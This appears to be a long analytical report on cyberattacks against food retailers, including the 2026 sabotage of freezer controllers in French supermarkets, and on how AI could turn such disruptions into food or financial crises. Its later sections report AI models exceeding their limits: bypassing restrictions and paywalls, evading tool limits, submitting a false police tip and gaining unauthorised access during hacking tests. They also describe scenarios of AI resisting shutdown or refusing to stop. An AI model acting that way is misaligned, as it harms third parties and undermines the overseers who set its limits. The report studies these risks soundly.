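JBS slaughters about a fifth of US cattle, and on 1 June 2021 the US industry slaughtered about a fifth fewer cattle than a week earlier. But the company's backups survived, and most of its plants were running again before it paid the ransom. JBS estimated that it lost less than one day's production.

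UNFI took three weeks to restore its ordering systems, but its lost sales equal only four to five days of normal business. It kept most goods moving with manual workarounds, though some Whole Foods shelves were empty. Marks and Spencer also went back to manual processes, which left gaps on its food shelves and increased waste.

The Co-op attack came closest to leaving people without food. The Co-op is the main grocer on some Scottish islands, where shoppers can't easily go to a competitor when it runs out of stock. The company sent extra deliveries to its most remote shops. The National Audit Office found that food remained available nationally.

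AI may not have helped the attackers much in any of these cases. Marks and Spencer's chairman said the intruders there got in partly by impersonating someone. AI makes impersonation easier, but criminals were doing it long before they had AI.

### The night of 11 October in France

On the night of Sunday 11 October 2026, attackers broke into freezer controllers at about 700 French sites and set the defrost temperature far too high. These controllers periodically warm the cooling coils to melt the ice that forms on them. Fires started in at least 15 cases, about 2% of the sites. These figures come from CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a French government report drawing on the country's cybersecurity agency and intelligence services.

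At one Intermarché supermarket near Bordeaux, a defrost cycle lasted eight hours and the temperature rose to about 50°C, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026). The attackers also changed alarm settings so that maintenance staff would not notice for hours, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the French security company Sekoia. In the morning, employees threw out boxes of spoiled meat and melted ice cream.

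Most of the victims were supermarkets, including stores in the Carrefour, Leclerc, Casino and Intermarché groups. CERT-FR also lists several small butcher shops, a slaughterhouse and food factories run by cooperatives. At the same time, the attackers interfered with equipment at some small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

About 300 of the shops belonged to Intermarché and its discount chain Netto, and fewer than 100 to Coopérative U, according to Martin's *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (2026). Intermarché and Netto have more than 2,000 shops in France, so the attack affected roughly one in seven of them. Dominique Schelcher, the head of Coopérative U, said it was unprecedented for attackers to target equipment essential to the food supply.

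Many of the controllers came from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. The company said the attack had affected a limited number of its systems, mostly older products, but not its own network, according to B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026). The attackers also hit other companies' equipment. At least two of the supermarkets used Dixell devices, according to Poireault's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (2026), and Kovacs' *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (2026) reports that Copeland controllers were affected too.

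No official total exists for the losses. One supermarket owner estimated they could reach tens of millions of euros nationwide, according to Reuters' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026). In the town of Haguenau, one shop lost tens of thousands of euros and another more than €200,000, according to Lazzaroni's *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos d'Intermarché* (2026).

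These figures are roughly consistent. A total loss of €30 million, for example, would average about €43,000 per site. Losses of €200,000 at every site would total €140 million, so losses that large were probably unusual. French households spend roughly half a billion euros a day on food, so a loss of €30 million, part of which was lost trade and not spoiled stock, would be about 6% of one day's spending.

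### The second wave and the blood service

Three weeks later, on the night of 1 to 2 November, shops in other countries found their freezers heating up in the same way. "Everything is ruined," a supermarket manager in southern Sweden told the broadcaster TV4. He couldn't change the temperature back.

This wave covered far more countries than the October attack but far fewer sites, just over 100 compared with 700, according to Reuters. More than 50 were in Belgium, according to Martin's *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (2026). One Belgian installation company called out its technicians at 1 a.m. and found about 20 affected units among the hundreds it manages. Those units needed physical modifications, so a software update alone would not have made them safe.

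Counts of the affected countries differ because reports kept coming in. gHale's *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (2026) lists seven, while Euronews' *Which countries in Europe have been hit by fridge cyber incidents?* (2026) counted nine on 3 November. DomainTools Investigations later named eleven, from Portugal to Estonia, and also reported attempted attacks on British meat processors.

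The attackers also reached cold rooms at three sites of the French national blood service, through a contractor that supplies refrigeration equipment. Lazzaroni's *Cyberattaque contre l'EFS* (2026), citing the newspaper Le Canard enchaîné, reports that they set some freezers that normally keep plasma at about −30°C to 110°C. The blood service had its own monitoring and alarms. Staff noticed quickly, then regained control of the equipment or moved the plasma elsewhere, and no blood products were lost (EFS, 2026).

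The blood service's experience suggests that a separate thermometer with its own alarm would be a cheap defence for supermarkets, because it still works when somebody has tampered with the controller. Researchers at the security company Claroty had already shown that a hacked controller could stop cooling while still displaying a normal temperature to staff.

### How governments responded

The European Commission held two coordination meetings on 3 November. Its spokesman said the attacks were not isolated but that it was too early to say who was responsible, according to Xinhua's *EU says supermarket cyberattacks not isolated, investigations ongoing* (2026). The next day the Commission, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Europol and two networks of national authorities urged companies to protect their systems immediately. The cybersecurity agency said the attacks showed "gaps" in security, according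 to O'Keeffe's *Cyber attacks on supermarket fridges across Europe show 'gaps' in security* (2026).

In August, refrigerators failed in at least six US military commissaries, the grocery shops that serve soldiers and their families. Pentagon investigators suspect a cyberattack and are working with French officials. In early November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published advice on protecting refrigeration systems, as Coker reports in *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026).

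France went furthest. On 9 November it blamed Iran, summoned the Iranian ambassador and said it would seek EU sanctions. Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation and asked for international arrest warrants, according to Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026). These measures may punish or deter the attackers, but they don't secure controllers that anyone can reach from the internet.

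### Warnings that came before the attacks

Hackers had attacked Danfoss controllers in supermarkets years earlier. In October 2025 the company told customers about an attack on Russian supermarkets at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, and another on 40 shops in Israel. It said all of these shops lacked adequate protection between the controllers and the internet. Earlier in 2025, CISA had published an advisory about three weaknesses in Danfoss controllers.

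Claroty published further weaknesses in the devices in August 2026 and counted more than 2,700 of them exposed to the internet. Sekoia also found more than 2,700 on 11 October, the day the French attack began. If the two counts are comparable, hardly any owners had acted on Claroty's warning. About 1,700 of the devices Sekoia found were in France, which may help explain why France suffered most.

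*Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (Euronews, 2026) reports that somebody was examining the refrigeration systems weeks before the attacks. Such probing is hard to use as a warning, because strangers scan devices on the internet all the time and most scans lead to nothing.

After the attack, about half of the exposed French systems had gone offline by the afternoon of 12 October. Sekoia thinks their owners had disconnected them. Roughly 850 remained exposed to further attacks.

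The law gave manufacturers little reason to protect old equipment. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026). But Martin reports that no law obliged them to fix the products involved in these attacks. From December 2027, EU law will require them to support a product for a period that reflects its expected lifetime.

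This law may even have made the old controllers less safe for a while. Danfoss told customers in 2025 that it was ending all service for some older products, citing recent European legislation that would require it to maintain security updates if it kept supporting them. A shop can use a refrigeration system for many years after that. Somebody has to pay to replace the controller or at least disconnect it from the internet, but a small butcher may not know that the problem exists.

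### Who did it

France attributes the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The attack came during the Iran war, which began in February. Iran routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks, and its mission to the United Nations did not respond to Reuters.

CERT-FR gives four pieces of evidence:

- The attackers' servers were also scanning industrial equipment of a type common in small power and water plants, with techniques that Shahid Kaveh had used since at least April.
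- The attackers searched for targets with a tool that the unit usually uses.
- A propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi in the attackers' systems.

The shared servers are the most persuasive evidence. The other evidence is weaker because other hackers can use the same search tool, the attack was already in the news by 13 October, and an impostor could plant some Farsi text. France may also have secret evidence from its intelligence services, but outsiders can't check it. DomainTools Investigations notes that no one has independently verified the French case.

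The unit's record makes the accusation more plausible. In March and April 2026 it claimed a sabotage campaign against Israeli and American interests, whose targets included Israeli refrigeration equipment. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by US agencies, had also linked the unit to attacks on industrial controllers. Three people told Reuters that Microsoft had privately connected Iran to the October attack at least two weeks before France did so publicly. This independently supports the accusation if Microsoft used its own data, but the company declined to comment.

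Two pro-Russian hacker groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed responsibility in a video. According to Shakirov's *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?* (2026), a channel on the messaging app Telegram suggested on the morning of 3 November that the attacks resembled Z-Pentest's earlier work. Less than nine hours later, NoName057(16) posted the video, which named the same two brands of equipment as the channel and offered no specific evidence.

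These groups normally boast about an attack straight away, but they had said nothing about the French one for three weeks. Their earlier attacks on industrial equipment had mostly hit single systems, not hundreds of the same type. Sekoia also dismisses the claim, partly because the passwords the hackers released as proof look like a collection of old stolen data. DomainTools Investigations considers the groups' involvement consistent with their methods, but unproven.

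Romania's national cybersecurity director doubted that any government was involved, because the attacks were technically simple. Their simplicity is weak evidence against government involvement, since a government has no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works. Saher Naumaan of the security company Proofpoint told Reuters that the sabotage showed less about Iran's skill than about "how exposed these systems are".

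France and Romania could both be right, because the French report covers only the October attack and Romania was among the countries affected in November. By then, news reports had described the October method in enough detail to inspire imitators, though Sekoia found that the two waves worked the same way. A Belgian official said investigators might never identify the people behind the November attack.

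The attacker's identity affects how long such a campaign might last. A criminal who wants a ransom has a reason to let the victim recover after payment. A military unit that wants to cause disruption doesn't need to make money from its attacks, and it can attack again whenever it finds another open system.

### What is known about AI's part

No investigator appears to have found that the attackers used AI. CERT-FR doesn't mention AI. The Belgian cybersecurity agency said on 2 November that it didn't know whether AI was involved, but was worried about a recent rise in attacks that used AI to find and exploit weaknesses. Britain's NCSC saw a similar rise from September, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI was used in the refrigeration attacks.

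The attackers could certainly have managed without AI. Somebody attacked the same kind of controller in Russian supermarkets in 2022, months before the first popular chatbot appeared. According to the French report, Shahid Kaveh has had ordinary programs for finding and controlling several makes of industrial equipment since at least June 2024. Such programs can change the settings on hundreds of devices in one night without AI.

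DomainTools Investigations calls the method "trivial" because the owners had left the systems connected to the internet with their default settings. Sekoia, however, saw an attacker try to exploit a flaw that nobody had publicly reported. On the evening of 1 November, the attacker targeted four decoys that Sekoia had set up on 12 October to look like Danfoss controllers. The attempt failed, so Sekoia never saw what the attacker planned to do next.

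The attacker therefore did more than try obvious passwords, at least in the second wave. AI is good at finding such flaws, but so are skilled people, and the attacker may have known about this one for years.

The clearest evidence about AI comes from the defenders. On 2 November, Sekoia's researchers gave the captured attack and the controller's software to GLM 5.3, a Chinese large language model (LLM). Within minutes, they had used it to confirm what the flaw allowed an attacker to do, according to IntelFusions. Sekoia warns that an attacker who knew of one such flaw and had a list of exposed controllers could use an LLM to prepare a reliable attack on hundreds of them within minutes.

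The test supports only part of that warning. The model explained a flaw that somebody else had already found and used, which is easier than discovering one. Sekoia did not use it to attack real shops, and a human expert might also have understood the captured attack quickly. But many people who want to sabotage a supermarket are not experts, and a model that can explain an attack in minutes would help them a great deal.

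AI's one documented role in the affair was in propaganda. Shakirov said the pro-Russian groups' video was AI-generated, and the BBC and the technology site Cybernews reported the groups' claim.

Better evidence may never appear. If the attackers used a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it might find their conversations in its records. If they ran a downloaded model on their own computers, investigators would probably have to seize those computers to find out.

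### A separate attack on Ahold Delhaize

Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch company that owns supermarket chains in Europe and the United States, also suffered a cyberattack in October 2026, which disrupted its websites and apps. By 20 October it had restored many of them in Europe and expected its American online shops to return within days, according to Arghire's *Ahold Delhaize Restoring Services Disrupted by Cyberattack* (2026). The company said that no customer data had been compromised.

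The company may not have disclosed who attacked it or how. The date is the only obvious connection with the refrigeration campaign, and the French report on that campaign doesn't mention the company. Grocers are often attacked anyway. Criminals disrupted Ahold Delhaize's American businesses in November 2024, and the Ukrainian grocery chain ATB confirmed an attack in early October 2026, when hackers were threatening to publish its data.

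### Whether anyone went short of food

The official accounts of the refrigeration attacks describe spoiled stock and fires but no shortage of food. Some people must have found their usual shop without meat or frozen food, and a few may have had no other shop nearby. Nobody has published how many people were affected or how many days each shop took to refill its freezers.

Several things limited the harm. Most shops in each chain were unaffected, so customers could go to another one. Tins, bread and other food that doesn't need refrigeration remained on sale. Lorries and warehouses mostly kept working, so a shop could restock as soon as its freezers were cold again. In the 2025 attacks, by contrast, UNFI and the Co-op had plenty of unspoiled food but struggled to send it to the right places, and took weeks to recover.

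The attackers reached hundreds of shops in one night, which would have taken an enormous number of people to do by hand. But they mostly destroyed food at the last stage of the supply chain, where each freezer holds a small part of the total. A distribution centre can supply 100 shops or more, so spoiling the stock in seven centres could affect as many shops as the October attack did, and would also destroy the food those shops needed to restock. The French report lists no supermarket distribution centre among the victims.

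## What would turn a disruption into a catastrophe

The attackers who tampered with freezers at about 700 French sites in October 2026 probably destroyed only a small part of what France eats in a day. To cause mass hunger, a failure would have to hit many companies at once, outlast food stocks, leave people without a workable substitute and defeat the government's efforts to help. A long collapse of payments and credit would need the same four conditions.

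The chances of meeting each of the four conditions multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one serious disruption in ten spreads across a country, one in ten of those lasts for months, substitutes fail in one in ten of those, and the government fails in one in ten of what remains. One serious disruption in 10,000 then becomes a catastrophe. If AI doubled the chance at every step, the figure would rise to 16 in 10,000, whereas a tenfold increase at a single step would raise it to 10 in 10,000. In practice the steps are not separate. A failure that stopped every supermarket's computers might also stop the computers of officials trying to help.

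### Whether AI makes each condition likelier

Of the factors that could turn a disruption into a catastrophe, simultaneous failure at many sites has the best evidence. AI makes it easier to attack each additional company, and many firms already depend on the same suppliers. In *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) said the authorities should assign a higher likelihood to several firms being disrupted at once. She also said that open-source models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. Companies with early access to a powerful model may therefore have less than a year to fix the weaknesses they find with it before attackers have a similar model.

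There is much less evidence that AI would make failures last longer. The longest of the well-known attacks on food companies disrupted ordering for only weeks, because technicians can rebuild software from backups. A longer failure would probably require an attacker who kept coming back, or the destruction of equipment such as large electricity transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. AI makes repeated attacks easier, but it also helps engineers find the weakness that let the attacker in. Breaking a widely used encryption method could do lasting damage even without repeated attacks or destroyed equipment, because replacing the method everywhere takes years.

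AI probably weakens substitutes slowly, as staff lose the skill of doing a job by hand. Other substitutes are disappearing for reasons unrelated to AI. Cash, for example, accounts for only about a tenth of payments in Britain.

The evidence about AI is thinnest for the fourth condition, a failed public response. AI could leave officials with less time to act, and false reports could mislead them, but governments are rehearsing. Breeden told Parliament in April that a group the Bank of England co-chairs had published two severe cyberattack scenarios for financial firms to test themselves against, in which the attackers use new AI tools. Governments have made food crises worse without AI, most clearly in 2008.

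### From the till to the grain port

A payment failure could stop people from buying food that is already in the shops. Suppose customers normally pay for 10% of their groceries in cash and could find twice that much cash if cards stopped working. Shops could then sell only 20% of what they normally do, and unsold fresh food would spoil. Sweden's central bank wanted shops to be able to take offline card payments for food, medicine and fuel by July 2026.

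People can also improvise. A strike closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months in 1970, and people went on paying with cheques that no bank would process until the strike ended. Shopkeepers and publicans accepted the cheques because they knew their customers. Supermarket chains today don't know their customers that well, and few customers carry a chequebook. But the strike is good evidence that a modern economy can survive a long banking failure if people have a way to keep track of debts.

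AI agents that shop for people could make a food shortage worse. Breeden gives "refill my fridge" as an example of what people may soon ask an agent to do. If many households' agents reacted to a warning of shortages by ordering extra, they could empty a warehouse before most of those households had heard the news. This is conjecture, because people still mostly use such agents for recommendations. Shops could, however, limit online orders within minutes, which is easier than limiting what customers buy in store.

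Trade credit connects banks to food much earlier in the chain. Suppose an importer buys 50,000 tonnes of wheat at $250 a tonne, or $12.5 million. The seller wants to be sure of payment before the ship leaves, but the importer gets its money only after selling the wheat weeks later. A bank therefore issues a letter of credit, a promise to pay once the seller proves it has shipped the wheat. If the seller doesn't trust the bank, or the bank stops issuing these letters, the seller won't load the ship. A country that imports most of its grain could then run short even though exporters have grain to sell.

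In *Exports and Financial Shocks* (2011), Mary Amiti and David Weinstein matched Japanese exporters to their main banks across two decades of financial crises. They found that when a firm's bank was in trouble, its exports grew more slowly relative to its domestic sales. The study didn't look at grain traders specifically or measure whether slower trade led to hunger. Governments can also step in with guarantees, as the G20 countries did in 2009.

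A sudden rise in grain prices can leave the companies that move grain short of cash. A merchant that owns wheat usually protects itself against a fall in price by selling futures, which are contracts to deliver wheat later at a price fixed today. If the price rises by $100 a tonne, a merchant with 100,000 tonnes gains $10 million on its wheat and loses $10 million on its futures. The exchange requires the $10 million in cash almost immediately, but the merchant receives the gain only when it sells the wheat. In the spring of 2008, some American grain companies stopped agreeing on prices with farmers in advance because they couldn't finance these payments.

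The most plausible way for AI traders to disrupt the food supply is probably to keep the price of wheat high for long enough to exhaust merchants' credit. A spike lasting a week could be enough. A spike that reversed within minutes, like the falls in past flash crashes, would do much less harm.

A food shortage can also damage the financial system. When food prices rise quickly, central banks may raise interest rates to control inflation, which lowers the value of bonds that banks already own. Such losses weakened Silicon Valley Bank. But a bank has months to prepare for a gradual rise in rates, so a food shortage would be more likely to add to a banking crisis than to start one.

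### The food price crisis of 2007 and 2008

The crisis of 2007 and 2008 shows roughly how much harm high food prices can do even when the world's overall harvest doesn't fail. The price of rice in Thailand, the usual benchmark, nearly tripled between late 2007 and May 2008, although the world's rice harvest had been good. Wheat and maize prices also rose steeply. Protests and riots broke out in dozens of countries, and Haiti's prime minister lost his job.

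Price rises on this scale can make food unaffordable for poor families. If a family spends 30% of its income on rice and the price doubles, it needs another 30% of its income to eat the same amount. Most such families don't have it, so they eat less or take children out of school. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated in 2009 that more than a billion people were hungry, but this often-quoted figure is a poor measure of what the crisis did. In 2012 the FAO changed its method and concluded that hunger had risen less than it first thought, partly because some large countries had kept the rise in world prices from reaching their own markets.

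Expensive oil, American and European support for biofuels made from crops, drought in Australia and low grain stocks all helped raise grain prices in 2007 and 2008. India and Vietnam then restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers, which pushed up the price elsewhere and gave other exporters a reason to do the same. Importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy before prices rose further. *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (Will Martin and Kym Anderson, 2011) estimates that such trade policies accounted for 45% of the increase in the world rice price and almost 30% of the increase for wheat.

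A wave of export bans works much like a bank run. Each government is safer if it acts before the others, but all are worse off when everyone acts. News that reserves are available can help end either one. In May 2008, it became known that Japan might release imported rice from storage. Prices soon began to fall, helped by new harvests, even though very little of that rice ever reached the world market.

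Economists still disagree about how much speculators contributed to the price rises. Michael Masters, a hedge fund manager, told the US Senate in May 2008 that pension funds and other investors had poured money into funds that track commodity prices, and that their buying was driving prices up. The agricultural economists Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders replied that the funds' purchases didn't predict later price rises. They also pointed to rice, whose price rose more than that of most other crops even though it was not among the funds' main holdings.

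Another objection to Masters is that wheat stocks were low in 2007 and 2008. If speculators had held the price above the level at which people wanted to eat all the wheat, the unsold wheat should have added to stocks. Those who blame speculation answer that people cut their food purchases only slightly when prices rise, so the surplus could be small and hard to see, especially if farmers and households are hoarding. In *The Food Crises* (2011), Marco Lagi, Yavni Bar-Yam and colleagues built a model with speculators and biofuels that closely fits FAO's price index. The close fit is weak evidence, because models with other causes might fit too.

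The case that speculators were not the main cause of the 2008 crisis is stronger, mostly because of rice. But it doesn't rule out speculators causing a short spike. In one simulation described earlier, algorithms learned to push prices above an asset's true value and sell to investors who chase trends. No study has tested whether AI traders would do this with wheat futures. If they did, the storage argument would offer little reassurance, because a spike could exhaust merchants' credit or frighten a government into banning exports long before any surplus built up in silos.

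### How much grain the world has in store

In 2008, the world's grain stocks equaled only about a fifth of its yearly use. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecast on 6 November that the ratio would be 32.4% at the end of the 2026/27 season, or almost four months of use. That is slightly above the previous season's ratio, which FAO had expected in February to be the highest since 2001.

If the world harvested 10% less grain than it uses each year, stocks of that size could in principle cover the gap for more than three years. But traders and mills always need some grain in ships and silos. FAO has traditionally treated stocks of about 17% or 18% of yearly use as the minimum for safety. Keeping that much in reserve would leave enough to cover the gap for roughly 17 months.

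Much of this grain is also unavailable to importers. China holds about half of the world's stocks and exports little of them. This season's increase is largely wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine, where FAO finds that disruption is holding back exports. FAO expects world wheat trade to fall by 8.6%.

Rice is even more exposed to export bans. FAO forecasts trade of 61.6 million tonnes in 2027, about 11% of what the world uses. India supplies roughly 40% of rice exports, so if it banned them all, importers would lose nearly 25 million tonnes. The world's rice stocks are almost nine times that amount, at 216.5 million tonnes, but China and India hold most of them. FAO reported on 4 December that the price of rice rose by 4.8% in November 2026, while maize became cheaper.

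Future harvests are also a concern. FAO expects the world to produce less nitrogen fertiliser in 2026, largely because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and farmers may use less because of high costs. In FAO's December release, its chief economist, Maximo Torero Cullen, described cereal markets as "highly vulnerable to further shocks" despite large stocks. An AI failure would be more dangerous in a year like this than in one with cheap fertiliser and open sea routes.

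### Damage that adds up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one very powerful AI system overwhelms humanity, from an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computers, lost trust and economic instability. None is fatal alone, but together they weaken society's ability to recover, until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

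Suppose a country can cope with losing 30% of its food deliveries for a week. Shops then close their stockrooms to save money, depots abandon paper records, and people stop carrying cash. If each change lowers the limit by 5 percentage points, the limit falls to 15%, and the country can no longer cope with a 20% loss that it could have handled before. Someone who looked only at past disruptions would have seen no warning, because the country survived all of them.

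The argument is a good reason not to be too reassured by the harmless outcome of earlier attacks. Its weak point is that societies also repair themselves. US exchanges added circuit breakers after the 2010 flash crash, and half of the exposed French refrigeration systems were offline the day after the October attack. Vulnerability accumulates only if AI and other changes weaken systems faster than people strengthen them. Kasirzadeh offers a way to think about this but doesn't measure the two rates, and no one has measured them for food or finance.

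*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower danger that doesn't end in a shock. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to look after people weakens. Companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI may also outcompete those that don't, so people could lose control even if nobody intends it.

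If most income went to AI companies and their owners, land, water and electricity would be used to produce whatever those owners wanted to buy, and people without wages might be unable to afford food, even though farms could easily grow enough. Famines have happened this way before. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that millions died in Bengal in 1943 mainly because the price of rice rose far beyond rural workers' wages, not because the harvest was exceptionally small. Historians dispute how small the harvest was.

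Voters could prevent this by taxing AI's profits and sharing the money, as many countries already do with other income. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may become less responsive to citizens once it no longer depends on their work and taxes. That step is the most speculative. Today's financial firms rarely let AI act with broad autonomy, and people still elect the governments that regulate them. Breeden, however, thinks that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's decisions is "unlikely to be realistic", which is consistent with the first stage of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

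### An AI system with a goal of its own

In the best-known scenario of AI catastrophe, a system deliberately acts against people. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable AI would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Such a system might manipulate markets to get money. It might also disrupt food or payments to keep people from interfering, or to divert the electricity and computers they use to something else.

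For this disruption to become a catastrophe, the AI system would have to keep a harmful goal for a long time, gain control of many companies' computers, and hold on to that control while people tried to remove it. It would also have to stop people from falling back on manual methods. There is evidence for a much smaller claim, that AI agents sometimes exceed the limits people set for them.

The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). During tests and internal use, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic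 cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the server belonged to a university and that one model had queried a state agency's database without paying.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders, saying it might have information. The form was meant for the Philadelphia police, but the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than 11 weeks later. A false tip in a spam folder can safely go unnoticed for that long, but a false order for half a million chickens would need to be caught sooner.

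Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Suppose a bank tells an agent to buy £1 million of bonds but forbids any order above £100,000. A persistent agent might get around the rule by placing ten orders of £100,000. A limit on the agent's total purchases would stop this, and the limit should be in software that the agent can't change.

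These actions fall far short of the scenario. In most of them the model was trying to finish a task people had set, not pursuing a separate goal, and Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects on the world. None involved food supplies or payments on a large scale. As Rijo points out, Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were or in what share of runs they occurred, so the report shows that the behaviour exists but not how common it is. The company has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations, and its new monitoring software blocked every case the company described.

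More serious cases came to light earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other case as severe.

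That figure is extremely low, but in most of the records the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. The rate was far higher in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked Claude Mythos 5 to hack a simulated network, deliberately gave it internet access and switched off its safeguards. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The result is worrying for anyone who deploys a strong hacking model without safeguards, but it doesn't predict what a supermarket's ordering agent would do.

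However, an agent can cause serious harm without a goal of its own. If it refuses to stop, it could keep selling or ordering after its owner's limits should have halted it. The damage would depend on how many copies were running and whether anything outside the agents could stop them.

### What could stop a financial collapse

Circuit breakers are the fastest safeguard. US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. A pause gives people time to check whether bad news is true and buyers time to find money. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities withdrew the rule. Circuit breakers on a stock exchange also don't stop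 withdrawals of bank deposits or sales of bonds that firms trade directly with one another.

Breeden has raised the possibility of something more specific to AI. In June she asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This was a question, not an announcement. A kill switch aimed only at AI agents could also backfire, depending on what the agents were doing:

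| Share of orders from AI agents | Sell orders left per 100 | Buy orders left per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of selling, 40% of buying | 30 | 60 |
| 50% of selling, 80% of buying | 50 | 20 |

In the first case, switching the agents off leaves twice as many buyers as sellers. In the second, it removes most of the buyers and makes the fall worse. A regulator would have to know which orders came from AI and decide within seconds whether to switch the agents off. Stopping all trading avoids this problem, but then nobody can sell assets to repay a loan. Attackers would also have a strong reason to trigger either kind of shutdown.

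Central bank lending is the most powerful tool against a run, because a central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs. It normally lends against collateral, assets that it can keep if the borrower doesn't repay. Silicon Valley Bank tried to borrow on its last evening but couldn't get enough collateral to the Federal Reserve in time. Agents that withdrew money within minutes would leave even less time, so banks would need to arrange the collateral in advance. The bank in the earlier example, which had £15 million available and faced £20 million of withdrawals in ten minutes, would survive if the central bank had already agreed to lend it £5 million automatically.

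A loan can't repair a bank's computers or correct forged records. Breeden therefore suggests looking at ways for one institution to take over another's basic functions, and points to Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022. Another option is to require key firms to have completely separate backup systems, or to be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from bare machines. Separate backups are expensive, and they help only if they don't run the same faulty software as the main systems.

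Britain's regime for critical third parties is meant to make such failures rarer, and Breeden says it could cover a company that provides AI to financial firms. A supermarket that uses the same company's AI may benefit indirectly, but the regime doesn't require anyone to consider what an outage would do to food supplies. A regulator also can't create a replacement for a supplier that has no equal competitor.

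The Financial Stability Board has proposed 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, and opened a consultation on them in June 2026. Its recommendations are not legally binding, so their effect depends on how far national regulators and firms adopt them. The practices are also for individual firms, whereas herding results from the combined decisions of many firms, so every bank could follow all 12 and still sell the same bonds in the same minute.

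### What could keep people fed

Food reserves give people time to recover from a sudden failure. Switzerland requires companies to store three to four months' worth of staples such as grain, rice and cooking oil, while Britain relies almost entirely on the stocks that companies choose to hold. But reserves have to match the shortage. Stored wheat helps after a bad harvest, but it doesn't help a town whose bakery has no electricity, and no country can store months of fresh milk.

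Governments can also misuse reserves. If they stock up during a shortage, they push prices up, as some rice importers did in 2008. If they try to hold prices steady for years, they usually run out of money or grain. AMIS (2025), a market information service that the G20 set up after the crisis, concludes that temporary measures can reduce price swings in an acute disruption but that long-term schemes to manage prices have rarely succeeded. This record favours a reserve with clear rules for emergencies over one that officials use whenever bread becomes expensive.

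Food stored at home is the easiest reserve to distribute, because the people who will eat it already have it. Sweden advises households to be able to manage for a week without outside help. If most households could, fewer people would rush to the shops on the first day, when panic buying does most harm. But poor families can't afford a spare week of food, so a government would still have to get cash or food parcels to them quickly.

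Manual fallback is the safeguard that companies are most likely to lose as they adopt AI, and the easiest for them to test. Suppose a supermarket chain has ten depots that each send out 240 lorries a day. Once a year it switches off the software at one depot for a day, and staff manage only half the usual loads by hand. The chain loses 120 loads, or one in 7,300 of the year's total, and other depots can make up the difference. It also finds out which passwords, printed lists and telephone numbers are missing. The drill doesn't test the most important case, in which all ten depots lose the system on the same morning and none has lorries to spare.

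## Why these failures are hard to predict

A supermarket chain deciding how much to spend on such drills would like to know how likely all ten depots are to lose their software on the same morning. Nobody can reliably estimate that, and central banks can't say how likely AI is to cause a financial crisis either. Some of the usual explanations are more convincing than others.

### Five quiet years

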